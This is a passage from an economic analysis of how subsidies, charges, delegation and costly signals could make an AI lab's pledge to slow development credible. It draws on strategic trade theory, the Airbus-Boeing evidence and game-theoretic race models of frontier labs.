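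In Carmichael's model, the country would lose nothing if the government abolished the programme. The government pays only because the firm expected it to pay and priced accordingly. Brander describes the government as "trapped by its own good intentions". A fund for AI safety could be trapped in the same way if labs announced the cost of slowing down before the government had fixed what it would pay.

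A firm that moves early also loses flexibility. Dewit and Leahy (2004), in *Rivalry in uncertain export markets*, model firms that can invest before or after they learn how strong demand will be. A firm that invests early can intimidate its rival, but it may build too much or too little. The home government generally wants its own firm to wait, because the subsidy already gives it the first-mover advantage and a firm that invests early to intimidate its rival spends too much.

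If demand is very uncertain, the firm waits to invest whatever the subsidy. At moderate uncertainty, Dewit and Leahy find that the government should pay less than the subsidy that would otherwise be best, because a larger one would tempt the firm to invest early. The government should accept early investment only when demand is fairly predictable. This suggests that a lab would lose the most by committing to a fixed pace when nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be or what it could earn.

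### New entrants and other firms at home

The models so far have two firms, and a subsidy changes how much each one sells. In *Endogenous Market Structures and Strategic Trade Policy*, Etro (2011) instead assumes that foreign firms can enter freely and do so until another entrant would lose money. He finds that the government should then subsidise exports whether firms compete on quantity or on price. This removes the ambiguity that Eaton and Grossman introduced, but the subsidy works through a different mechanism.

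If every firm in the quantity example must also pay a fixed cost of 9, the market without a subsidy supports three firms, one at home and two abroad. Each makes 3 units at a margin of 3 and just covers its fixed cost. If the home government pays its firm 3 per unit, that firm makes 6 units and one of the foreign firms leaves. The other foreign firm still makes 3 units at a margin of 3. After the fixed cost, the home country gains 9 instead of nothing, and buyers pay the same price as before.

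Etro proves that under free entry, the subsidy changes the number of foreign firms but not the choices of those that remain. A tax fails even under price competition, because a home firm that raised its price would attract new entrants until the extra profit was gone. Etro also extends the case for subsidies to R&D in international patent races. If frontier AI worked this way, funding one lab might discourage others from entering, but it would not lead any rival still in the race to change its pace.

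The subsidy result also depends on how many of the firms belong to the subsidising country. Brander cites a 1984 analysis by Avinash Dixit, who showed that a subsidy makes home firms take sales from each other as well as from foreign firms. Suppose two home firms face one foreign firm in the original example, with no fixed costs. Without a subsidy, each firm makes 3 units, so the home firms together make 6, which is the first mover's output. The best subsidy is therefore zero. With three home firms and one foreign firm, the government should tax the home firms.

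Subsidising only one of two home firms doesn't help the country either, because the country's gain depends on the two firms' combined output. The favoured firm would profit partly at the other's expense, and the extra output would push the price too low. This would matter to a US government that wanted to shift profits from abroad, because several of the leading labs are American.

### Subsidies that rivals cannot see

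An export subsidy is fairly easy to administer. Customs officers can count aircraft leaving the country, and the government can publish the rate it pays on each one.

If the home government paid its subsidy of 3 per unit in secret, the foreign firm would still produce 4 units. The home firm would produce 5.5, and the margin would fall to 2.5. The home firm's profit would be 30.25, but the country would gain 13.75 after paying the subsidy, less than the 16 it gained without one. A government could also announce a subsidy that it never pays, so a careful rival would want evidence that the money was being paid, and on what terms.

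Governments often have reasons to hide evidence of their subsidies. Dewit and Leahy note that most countries secretly subsidise exports despite the World Trade Organization's prohibition, for example through cheap loans to exporters. Such loans can change what the recipient does, but a rival that cannot estimate their value may not respond to them. Subsidies for safety are harder to measure, because nobody can count safety the way customs officers count aircraft.

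### What public money costs

The worked example leaves out the cost of raising the money. Taxes discourage some useful work and investment, and Brander cites estimates that each dollar raised costs the economy between $1.17 and $1.56.

These numbers are large enough to wipe out the gain in the example. The subsidy of 3 per unit costs taxpayers 18 and benefits the country by 2. At 1.17 per dollar, raising the 18 costs an additional 3.1, so the country is worse off by about 1. A subsidy of about 1 per unit would still benefit the country, but by only 0.3. If raising a dollar costs more than 1.33, which is well within the range, no subsidy is worthwhile.

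Foreign shareholders weaken the case in the same way, because the country pays the whole subsidy but receives only part of the profit. In the example, if raising money is free, even the first dollar of subsidy is a mistake when foreigners own more than a quarter of the firm. This matters for any AI lab with foreign investors, at least if the government's aim is national profit. A government paying to avoid a catastrophe can justify a higher cost, but it needs to know how much risk the subsidy removes.

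Subsidies also draw people away from other work. Brander describes a model by Dixit and Gene Grossman in which several export industries depend on the same fixed supply of scientists. When a subsidy lets one firm expand, firms in other industries have to contract. If the industries are alike and the government must offer them all the same rate, the subsidies bring no benefit. David Ulph and Alan Winters reached a more favourable result by letting scientists move between countries in their model. An R&D subsidy can then pay for itself partly by attracting foreign researchers. The effects of subsidising an AI lab would therefore depend on whether the lab hired new people or took them from other labs' safety teams.

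### The evidence from aircraft

Large passenger aircraft seem to suit the theory well. Very few firms make them, development costs are enormous, and European governments have openly supported Airbus against Boeing. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) simulated competition between the Airbus A300, which began selling in large numbers in 1979, and the Boeing 767, which entered service in 1982.

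Baldwin and Krugman treated the two aircraft as identical and let the firms choose how many to build each year until 1998. Each firm paid $1.5 billion for development, and its direct production costs fell by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the total number it had built. They then adjusted the model to match conditions in 1984, when an aircraft cost $50 million and Airbus had 39.6 per cent of the market. To do this, they had to set Airbus's production costs 17.2 per cent higher than Boeing's once both had built the same number.

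The size of the subsidy was harder to determine. Airbus borrowed from governments and had to repay only if it made enough profit, so its loans were more like shares. Baldwin and Krugman assumed that the governments would accept a lower return than a private investor. In their central case, Airbus lost money even if its backers wanted no return. At a 5 per cent rate of return, the loss was about $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars, far below the $10–12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested.

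To see who gained, they compared this history with one in which Airbus never entered and airlines waited to buy from Boeing. The table gives the effect of Airbus's entry in billions of 1974 dollars.

| | Europe | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' gain | 1.43 | 2.30 | 1.81 |
| Cost of the subsidy | −1.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Boeing's lost profit | 0 | −5.28 | 0 |
| Total | −0.04 | −2.98 | 1.81 |

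Competition from Airbus mainly benefited buyers. Without Airbus, Boeing would have charged $69 million for a 767 in 1984 instead of $50 million. Boeing lost most of its profit, but that profit did not go to Airbus, and Europe roughly broke even only because European buyers also paid less. The basic theory does not count benefits to buyers as part of the home country's gain. Baldwin and Krugman warn that this omission is likely to mislead when a large share of the product is sold at home.

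The simulation also gives little support to the idea that a subsidy makes the rival retreat. Boeing developed the 767 despite Europe's backing for Airbus, whereas in Spencer and Brander's illustration it stays out of a market with room for only one producer. In Baldwin and Krugman's central case, the subsidy lowers Boeing's profits, but Boeing still builds 573 aircraft, slightly more than the 542 it would have built alone, because lower prices enlarge the market.

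Europe's result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the public accepts a return of 3 per cent, Europe gains about $0.5 billion, while at 10 per cent it loses nearly $0.9 billion. If airlines are less sensitive to price, the subsidy costs only $0.3 billion and European buyers gain close to $2 billion. If airlines are more sensitive, the subsidy costs about $2 billion and buyers gain about $1 billion. The United States loses in every version of this comparison that Baldwin and Krugman tried.

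In comments published with the study, the economist Richard Harris objected that Baldwin and Krugman had inferred the subsidy from the model instead of measuring it, and had ignored the help that Boeing received from American defence spending. Catherine Mann, also an economist, pointed out that McDonnell-Douglas might have entered if Airbus had not, in which case Boeing would have had no monopoly to lose. She also thought it mattered whether Airbus needed one infusion of capital or a subsidy on every future aircraft. These objections make the dollar figures doubtful but do less to weaken the finding that buyers gained from competition. McDonnell-Douglas, however, might have given buyers some of the same benefit without public money.

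Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik had more years of data for *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (2004). They estimated how airlines choose among wide-bodied aircraft, then used the results to study Airbus's and Boeing's pricing under several assumptions about how the two firms compete. In 1992 the United States and the European Community had agreed to limit aircraft subsidies, partly by capping direct government support at a third of development costs. Irwin and Pavcnik found that prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after the agreement, as they would expect if the firms' marginal costs had risen by 5 per cent. Like the simulation, this suggests that airlines had received part of the benefit of the subsidies through lower prices.

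Irwin and Pavcnik also simulated the arrival of the Airbus A380, a very large aircraft not yet in service. They predicted that it could reduce the Boeing 747's share of the long-range wide-bodied market by up to 14.8 percentage points, depending on the discounts Airbus offered. They also predicted that it would take even more market share from Airbus's existing wide-bodied aircraft. Support for a new product can therefore hurt a rival while raising the recipient's total sales by much less than the new product sells.

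Both studies look at how subsidised aircraft affected prices and sales. The commitment argument depends on a rival learning of a subsidy and changing its plans because of it, and neither study isolates that step. The aircraft industry therefore offers good evidence that government money can keep a competitor in a market, but much weaker evidence that it can make a rival hold back.

### Five questions for AI labs

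The premises carry over to frontier labs as follows.

| Premise | What happens in trade if it fails | Question about AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| The rival does less when the subsidised firm does more | The best policy can become a tax | If one lab slows down, do its rivals slow down or speed up? |
| The government moves first and keeps its word | The subsidy has no effect, or firms exploit it | Can the government fix its terms before labs make their plans, and keep to them for several generations of models? |
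| The number of firms is fixed | The subsidy changes who is in the market instead of how rivals behave | Would new labs, or other labs in the same country, take the place of one that slows down? |
| Anyone can count the output and see the subsidy | The rival does not respond | Can funders measure a lab's pace and safety, and can rivals see what the lab is paid for? |
| Public money costs no more than it delivers | The gain shrinks or becomes a loss | How much risk does each public dollar remove, and who else benefits? |

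## What a subsidy does to a pledge of slowness

Brander and Spencer's subsidy works by convincing the foreign firm that the home firm will produce more. A lab that pledges to move slowly has to convince its rivals of the opposite, so an ordinary subsidy would undermine the pledge. If a government pays part of the cost of every training run, the lab has a reason to do more, and rivals who learn of the funding should expect the lab to move faster than it pledged.

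Much of what a government can offer a lab subsidises speed. Examples include unlimited cheap computing power, a loan guarantee that lowers the interest on the lab's next data centre, and a contract for whichever lab has the most capable model. A lump sum, such as a fixed grant, does not change the lab's best response. Neither does a fixed allotment of computing power if the lab would have bought more than that anyway, because it still pays the market price for each chip beyond the allotment. The exception is a lab that wants to go faster but cannot borrow the money, since it may spend the grant on doing so.

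To make slowness credible, a funder can charge the lab for each unit of speed, or pay it for each unit it gives up. Both have the same effect on pace. Suppose a lab would normally go at speed 4, and a funder pays it 3 for each unit by which it stays below that. At speed *x* the payment is

3(4 − *x*) = 12 − 3*x*,

which is a lump sum of 12 less a charge of 3 per unit of speed. The charge determines how fast the lab goes. The lump sum affects only whether the lab signs.

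### One contract in two games

How the contract affects the lab's payoff depends on its rival. Suppose two labs each choose a speed, in arbitrary units, and let *x* be a lab's own speed and *y* its rival's. In the first game the speeds are strategic substitutes, and each lab's payoff has the same form as profit in the export example:

*x*(12 − *x* − *y*).

In the second game the speeds are strategic complements, and each lab's payoff is

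48 + 4*x* − *x*² + *xy* − 12*y*.

The payoffs include danger as well as profit. In the second game, the term −12*y* means that a rival's speed greatly harms the lab, as it would if that speed raised the risk of a catastrophe for both. The term *xy* means that a lab gains more from its own speed when its rival is fast.

If the other lab's speed is *y*, a lab's best response is (12 − *y*)/2 in the first game and (4 + *y*)/2 in the second. Without a contract, both labs choose a speed of 4 in either game, and each gets a payoff of 16. The table shows what happens when a funder offers a contract to lab 1 only. Lab 1's speed is listed first, and its payoff excludes any money that passes between it and the funder.

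| Contract for lab 1 | Speeds, first game | Lab 1's payoff | Speeds, second game | Lab 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 16 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| Subsidy of 3 per unit of speed | 6 and 3 | 18 | 6 and 5 | 6 |
| Charge of 3 per unit of speed | 2 and 5 | 10 | 2 and 3 | 22 |

If lab 1 slowed from 4 to 2 and lab 2 stayed at 4, lab 1's payoff would fall from 16 to 12 in both games. But in the first game lab 2 responds by speeding up to 5, which lowers lab 1's payoff further, to 10. In the second it responds by slowing to 3, which raises lab 1's payoff to 22.

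A promise alone would achieve neither result. If lab 1 pledged to go at 2 and lab 2 believed it, lab 1 would do best in either game by going at 3.5, which would gain it 2.25. With the charge, lab 1 would pay 4.5 for the extra 1.5 units of speed, more than it would gain, so it keeps its pledge.

In the first game, lab 1 won't accept the charge without compensation. If the funder instead pays it 3 for each unit below 4, lab 1 slows to 2 and receives 6, which brings its total back to 16. The funder has paid for two units of slowness, but the labs' combined speed falls by only one, from 8 to 7, because lab 2 speeds up from 4 to 5. If the danger comes mainly from whichever lab is in front, the subsidy has increased it.

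In the second game, lab 1 could pay the total charge of 6 itself and still have its original payoff of 16, so it needs someone to enforce the charge but does not need the money. The combined speed falls from 8 to 5. Lab 1 would do even better under a charge of 6 per unit, which would stop it completely, slow lab 2 to a speed of 2 and raise lab 1's payoff to 24. This last result is a reason not to take the numbers literally, since a real lab that stopped completely would soon have no customers and little influence.

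Credible slowness benefits a lab if its rivals slow down too, but hurts it if they speed up, which also offsets part of the slowdown. Whether rivals in frontier AI speed up or slow down matters more than how generous the funder is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) fits a model to a scenario with three labs. In that model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less, and their response depends on the prize for winning.

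Suppose the funder offers the charge to both labs and returns the money to them as lump sums. In the second game, each lab does better by signing, whether or not the other signs. When both sign, they go at speed 1 and get 40 each. In the first game, if both signed, they would go at speed 3 and get 18 each, which is better than the 16 each gets if neither signs. But a lab that refuses while its rival signs gets 25, and a lab that signs while its rival refuses gets 10. Each lab therefore refuses, as in a prisoner's dilemma, unless the funder can make the contract conditional on both signing.

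The labs' gains may also come at someone else's expense. Brander calls the export tax a "facilitating device" when firms' choices are strategic complements, because it helps the firms reach a more collusive outcome and buyers pay higher prices. Two labs that slow down together might be reducing a danger to everyone, or they might be saving themselves the cost of competing. The payoffs in the second game do not show which, so a government would have to separately examine the effects on customers and on the risk.

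Economists have found a similar reversal in environmental policy. A pollution standard raises a firm's costs, much as a charge does. A government can gain by setting the standard too low when exporters compete on quantity, and too high when they compete on price. Likewise, a government that wanted its own labs to win might set safety requirements too low if it thought foreign labs would slow down in response to a faster competitor.

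### Tough and soft commitments

*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) classifies the investments that firms make before they compete. An investment makes a firm tough if it leads the firm to compete in a way that hurts its rival, as a large factory does. It makes the firm soft if it leads the firm to compete in a way that helps its rival. For example, a firm with many loyal customers has less reason to cut its prices. Whether a firm should invest more or less than it otherwise would depends on whether the investment makes it tough or soft and on how its rival will respond.

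| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| The investment makes the firm tough | Top dog: invest more | Puppy dog: invest less |
| The investment makes the firm soft | Lean and hungry look: invest less | Fat cat: invest more |

A teaching page, *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, illustrates the four strategies with Philips's 1982 decision on whether to build a plant in the United States to press compact discs, with Sony as a possible competitor. As a top dog, Philips would build a big plant to keep Sony out. As a puppy dog, it would stay out so that Sony would stay out too. As a fat cat, it would build a small plant so that Sony would not feel threatened. With a lean and hungry look, it would stay out and put the money into other audio products, because a commitment that made it soft would make Sony tougher.

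A subsidy on speed makes a lab a tougher competitor, while a charge on speed makes it a softer one. "Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry" (1985) models a subsidy that leads a firm to expand and its foreign rival to cut back, which economists call a "top dog" strategy. If a lab's rivals slow down when it does, accepting a charge is a "fat cat" strategy, in which the lab benefits from being softer. If they speed up instead, the lab should refuse the charge and anything else that would soften it, a strategy known as the "lean and hungry look".

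The remaining case, the puppy dog, is a lab that should turn down a subsidy on speed because its rivals would speed up too. In the second game, such a subsidy reduces lab 1's payoff from 16 to 6, not counting the 18 it receives from the government. With that money its total is 24, so it would accept the subsidy. Both labs would then go faster at taxpayers' expense, although both would have gained by going slower.

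Funding for safety research can make a lab tough or soft. If better safeguards let the lab release a more capable model at the same level of risk, it may use them to go faster, and rivals should expect it to. If the grant instead requires the lab to finish tests before it starts training another model, the grant slows the lab down. A funder that wanted to support a pledge of slowness would need to know which effect its grant would have.

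### What accepting the money reveals

Accepting a subsidy can also send rivals what economists call a signal. If a lab accepts conditions that a reckless lab would refuse, rivals could infer that it cares about safety. A signal has an effect only if rivals are unsure of the lab's motives, whereas a commitment changes what the lab will do even if everyone already understands them.

The study *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It describes four kinds of costly signal, a term that it uses for some commitments too:

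- Tying hands means making a public promise that will be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs come later, such as the cost of continuing to verify what an AI system does.
- Reducible costs come first, but the sender can recover them over time, depending on what it does. Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily is an example.

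In one of the study's cases, Anthropic held back its Claude model until another company had released a similar product. The study classifies this decision as an installment cost.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice of this kind in April 2026. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, the company published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but withheld the model from the public because it was good at hacking. It gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences. Withholding the model was evidence that Anthropic would give up some revenue to avoid a danger, but it did not limit how fast the company could develop its next model. Rivals could also learn from the report how far Anthropic had got, which might have encouraged them to speed up.

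In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and explain why a sacrifice may not convince them. If the sacrifice is a sunk cost, the country cannot recover it by behaving well, so it does not change what the country will want to do later. It could still reveal good intentions if only a restrained country would make it. But Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive country would make it too, because a country that can exploit the power it acquires has more to gain from being trusted.

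The two games suggest that labs differ from countries in this respect, though sacrifices are still an expensive way for them to communicate. Suppose lab 1 dislikes each unit of its own speed as much as a charge of 3, but lab 2 thinks it is an ordinary lab. In both games, lab 2 then goes at 4 and lab 1 at 2.5. If lab 2 learned the truth, the speeds would be the same as under the charge, 2 and 5 in the first game and 2 and 3 in the second. A safety-minded lab therefore wants its rivals to know its motives in the second game, because they would slow down, but would prefer them to think it was reckless in the first, where knowing its motives would make them speed up.

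In the second game, being recognised as safety-minded is worth 9.75 to the safety-minded lab, counting its dislike of speed. An ordinary lab that passed for safety-minded would gain 8.25, because its rival would slow to 3 while it went at 3.5 itself. Only the safety-minded lab would make a sacrifice of 9, so a sacrifice of that size would tell the two apart, but it would leave the safety-minded lab with a net gain of only 0.75.

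In the first game, a conditional payment can reveal which labs are safety-minded. Suppose a funder offers 4 to any lab that binds itself to a speed of 2. An ordinary lab refuses because it would end up with 14 instead of 16. A safety-minded lab accepts because it was already going at 2.5 and gives up little. Its rival then knows that the lab is safety-minded and speeds up from 4 to 5, so the payment raises the two labs' combined speed by half a unit.

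An offer of more than 6 would also attract ordinary labs. Observers could then learn nothing about a lab's motives from its acceptance, but each ordinary lab that signed would slow from 4 to 2. So the offers that best identify safety-minded labs slow labs down least, because the labs that accept them would have gone slowly anyway.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. In their version, a country would place assets in escrow with a third party and recover them only if it kept its promise. Because the country would lose the assets by breaking its promise, this works even if nobody trusts its intentions. But if powerful AI made the economy grow enormously, a deposit that seems very large today might seem trivial later. A lab close to a decisive lead would be similarly tempted to break its pledge, so a charge that holds it to a slow pace this year might be far too small for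 the next generation of models.

### Handing control to someone else

A lab could also make slowness credible by letting someone with different aims set its pace. Schelling observed in 1960 that people often make a threat believable by giving the decision to someone known to be willing to carry it out. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applies this to companies. In his example, another firm might enter a monopolist's market. Once it has entered, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, so a threat to fight is not credible. But if the monopolist's managers are known to prefer a fight, the other firm stays out, and the owners earn more than if the managers cared only about profit.

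Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, work out how owners would use pay to create such managers. Each owner first decides how much the manager's pay depends on profit and how much on sales revenue. The managers then compete, each knowing how the other is paid. When the managers compete on quantity, the owners give them a reason to sell more than would maximise profit.

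An owner can get the same effect as the export subsidy, without a government, by paying the manager partly on sales revenue. In the export example, suppose the home firm's unit cost is 6 and its owner bases the manager's pay half on profit and half on sales revenue. Costs reduce only the profit half, so the manager acts as if the unit cost were 3. The firm therefore makes 6 units and its rival makes 3, just as they would with a subsidy of 3 per unit. If the rival's owner does the same, the best weight on sales for each is two fifths, and each firm earns 11.52 instead of the 16 it would earn if both managers were paid on profit alone.

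When firms sell different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners instead penalise their managers for sales. The managers then keep prices high, and both firms earn more than they would if the managers maximised profit. A lab would be doing something similar if it gave control over its pace to people who worried about catastrophe more than its shareholders did. Shareholders would benefit from this in this price-setting game, but in the first game they would want a chief executive more aggressive than themselves.

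Delegation has an advantage over a fixed limit on speed, because the delegate can respond to new information. Fershtman and Judd point out that owners who are uncertain about costs or demand will not want to fix a manager's output or price in advance. A cap on a lab's speed may likewise prove too loose or needlessly strict, whereas a safety-minded board could look at test results before deciding how fast to go. Rivals would find it harder to predict the lab's exact speed, but could still expect it to be slower than before.

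Delegation influences rivals only if they know the delegate's aims and there are few enough labs for one to affect the others. Fershtman and Judd show that when firms compete on quantity and have similar costs, owners return to rewarding managers for profit alone as the number of firms grows. If many labs were close to the frontier, replacing one lab's leadership would do little to change the others' plans.

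A government could get a lab to delegate by buying an equity stake that gave safety-minded directors a veto over starting large training runs. The government could pay a lump sum, because the veto would slow the lab. But delegation makes a pledge credible only if the owners cannot easily take the decision back, so trustees whom the board only has to consult, like Anthropic's, are not enough.

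## Whether rivals slow down when one lab does

A funder that pays one lab to slow down needs to know how the other labs will respond, but there is little experience to draw on. The clearest real test so far, Anthropic's six-week training delay, was still under way in early December 2026. Most of the evidence therefore comes from economists' models of the race and from an experiment in which people, and later language models, played a simplified version of it.

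### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who doubt that labs can slow down often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that this is wrong if a catastrophe is likely enough or bad enough. Two players each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. A player that builds it alone gains *W* if the AI is safe, but both players lose *D* if it is not, which happens with probability *q*. Building alone is therefore worth

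(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*,

which is more than 0 only if *q* is less than *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, each player prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it matches the shared-danger column of the first table. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because neither player can lose if both hold back.

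*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a similar condition for two countries. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. That increase is worth 16. If the danger from accelerated development lowers each country's payoff by less than 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers each payoff by more than 16, both do best by going slowly together.

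But if one country accelerates anyway, both face the danger, so in this model the other doesn't increase it by accelerating too. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium no matter how great the danger is. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race between states a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

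If the labs are in a stag hunt, one lab's credible pledge could be enough to slow its rival. However, the threshold depends on how much the rival's leaders value winning. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who valued winning as much as they feared catastrophe would have a threshold of 50 per cent.

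Labs that disagree about the danger may also respond differently to a rival's restraint. Suppose two labs both think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but one puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The more worried lab would hold back if its rival did, but the other would build even if it fully believed the worried lab's pledge.

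### Choosing a pace

The best reply to the stag-hunt argument is that labs choose how fast to build, not just whether to build, and going slightly faster adds only slightly to the danger. In Gan's model, each lab can therefore gain by speeding up even if the race as a whole is very likely to end in catastrophe.

The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends a fixed 5 per cent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that spends more on capability gets through the period sooner, but with less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a stake worth *B*, and one lab also wins a commercial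 prize worth Π. A lab's expected payoff is

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + Π*p*).

Here e^(−*H*) is the probability that no catastrophe occurs, where *H* is the average danger that the labs' research creates. *T* is the number of months the lab takes to finish, *r* is its monthly discount rate, and *p* is its chance of winning the prize. Each month that a lab finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning the prize over that rival by the same factor. With Gan's numbers, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by 2.5.

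Those numbers are illustrative. Gan takes four of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario has three labs, and at full speed the period lasts 18 months with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. That probability falls to about 40 per cent if the government caps the risk each company may take. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times the stake and that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He then sets the value of a lead so that this spending is an equilibrium.

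Under a common rule that set the same research share for every lab, the labs' combined payoff would be highest at a share of 0.06 per cent. This would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent. But the labs would not keep to this pace voluntarily. If one lab sped up enough to finish a month sooner, the added danger would reduce its expected payoff by about 0.08 per cent, while the earlier finish and better chance of winning the prize would raise it by 2.75 per cent. Each lab would therefore speed up, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and all three would end up much worse off.

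Gan's labs race because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger its own speed poses to the others. If finishing early did not help a lab win the prize, the labs would spend 0.33 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 12 per cent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its own research added, they would spend 3.1 per cent, and the risk would be 33 per cent. Competition for the prize therefore speeds up the race more in this case, but ignoring the danger to others matters more when Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25 per cent. Labs would then spend 5.2 per cent without competition for the prize, and 3.1 per cent if they competed but counted all the danger.

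In theory, labs could remove both causes by publishing every capability finding immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. Gan notes that in practice, publication is delayed, leaves out private research and helps foreign rivals.

### How the size of the prize affects rivals

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint changes its rivals' incentives only through their chances of winning the prize. By improving its chances, a lab that finishes a month sooner raises its expected payoff by a proportion of about

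κΠ*p*(1 − *p*) / (*B* + Π*p*),

where κ, the value of a lead, is 0.075 in Gan's example. When one lab slows down, *p* rises for every other lab. A lab with a better chance of the prize has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if its chance is still below one half, the contest has also become closer, so each month it saves improves its chance by more. This is a reason to speed up.

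With two evenly matched labs, each already has a chance of one half, so the contest cannot get any closer and the rival slows down. With more labs, the outcome depends on the size of the prize. Gan shows that if *N* evenly matched labs are racing and one slows down a little, the others slow down too only if

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2).

| Number of labs | Each lab's chance of the prize | Rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than | Prize as a share of the industry's total value at that point |
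|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3 times the stake | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 8 times the stake | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 15 times the stake | 3/4 |

For example, suppose the prize is worth three times the stake. With two evenly matched labs, saving a month is worth 2.25 per cent of each lab's expected payoff. If one slows down, the other's chance of winning rises to 60 per cent and a month is worth only 1.9 per cent to it, so it slows down too. With four evenly matched labs, saving a month is worth 2.4 per cent to each. If one slows down and another's chance rises from 25 to 30 per cent, a month is worth 2.5 per cent to that lab, so it speeds up if it can.

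Gan's three-lab example falls exactly on the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up, so if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals do not change their pace. By Brander and Spencer's logic, the lab gains nothing from committing, because a first mover's advantage comes entirely from its rivals' response. Five AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. If all five were evenly matched, the prize would have to be worth more than 15 times the stake each lab keeps anyway for the others to follow one that slowed down. Nobody has measured this ratio in the real industry.

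Rivals are most likely to follow when the prize is large, but a large prize also makes every lab race harder. If the prize in the three-lab example were only as large as the stake, racing labs would use 8 per cent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. But if one of them then slowed down a little further, the other two would speed up. If the prize were worth nine times the stake, the labs would have more reason to follow one another, but all three would already be using the maximum of 95 per cent for capability research, and the risk would be 81 per cent.

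A large government contract for whichever lab builds the best model would increase the prize, while a government guarantee to keep every lab in business would increase the stake. By Gan's formula, the guarantee would slow the race as a whole but make rivals less likely to follow a lab that slowed down further.

The 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn is more favourable to pledges because rivals in it slow down in response to credible caution.

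### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Large restraint works differently from small restraint because it takes a lab almost completely out of the contest. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share from 50 to 0.06 per cent, the other two are left in something close to a two-lab race and reduce their own shares only to 35 per cent. The table compares this outcome with a full race and a common rule. The payoffs come from putting Gan's figures into his formula, with the stake equal to 1.

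| | All three race | One lab slows down | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research share of the lab that slows down | 50% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Research share of each other lab | 50% | 35% | 0.06% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 57% | 6% |
| Payoff to the lab that slows down | 0.48 | 0.38 | 1.59 |
| Payoff to each other lab | 0.48 | 1.01 | 1.59 |

One lab's restraint reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, which is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Most of this comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had kept their research shares at 50 per cent, the risk would have fallen from 75 to about 61 per cent, so their response accounts for about 4 of the 18 points. Less extreme restraint achieves a similar proportion of the common rule's reduction. If one lab cuts its research share to 10 per cent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 per cent and the risk falls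 to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three labs went to 10 per cent.

The restrained lab loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. The two rivals together gain about ten times what the restrained lab loses, so they could easily compensate it. But each would prefer to let the other pay, which is a reason for a government to collect the money. The payoffs also exclude the harm a catastrophe would do to people who don't own part of a lab.

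These figures depend on Gan's assumption that each lab creates a third of the danger. If the danger came mainly from the most advanced lab, one lab's restraint would reduce it by much less, since the other two would still be at 35 per cent. Gan also has each lab choose one research share and keep it throughout, so labs cannot punish a rival that speeds up or reward one that waits.

The White House Accord commits its signatories to internal controls and independent audits, but it is not a common rule in this sense because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan finds that it leaves each lab's gain from speeding up essentially unchanged. If audits led every lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety research, up from 5 per cent, the labs would use some of the extra safety to race harder. They would raise their capability research to 75 per cent, and the risk would be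 54 per cent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on pace, the risk would be 4 per cent.

### Firms that can respond to each other

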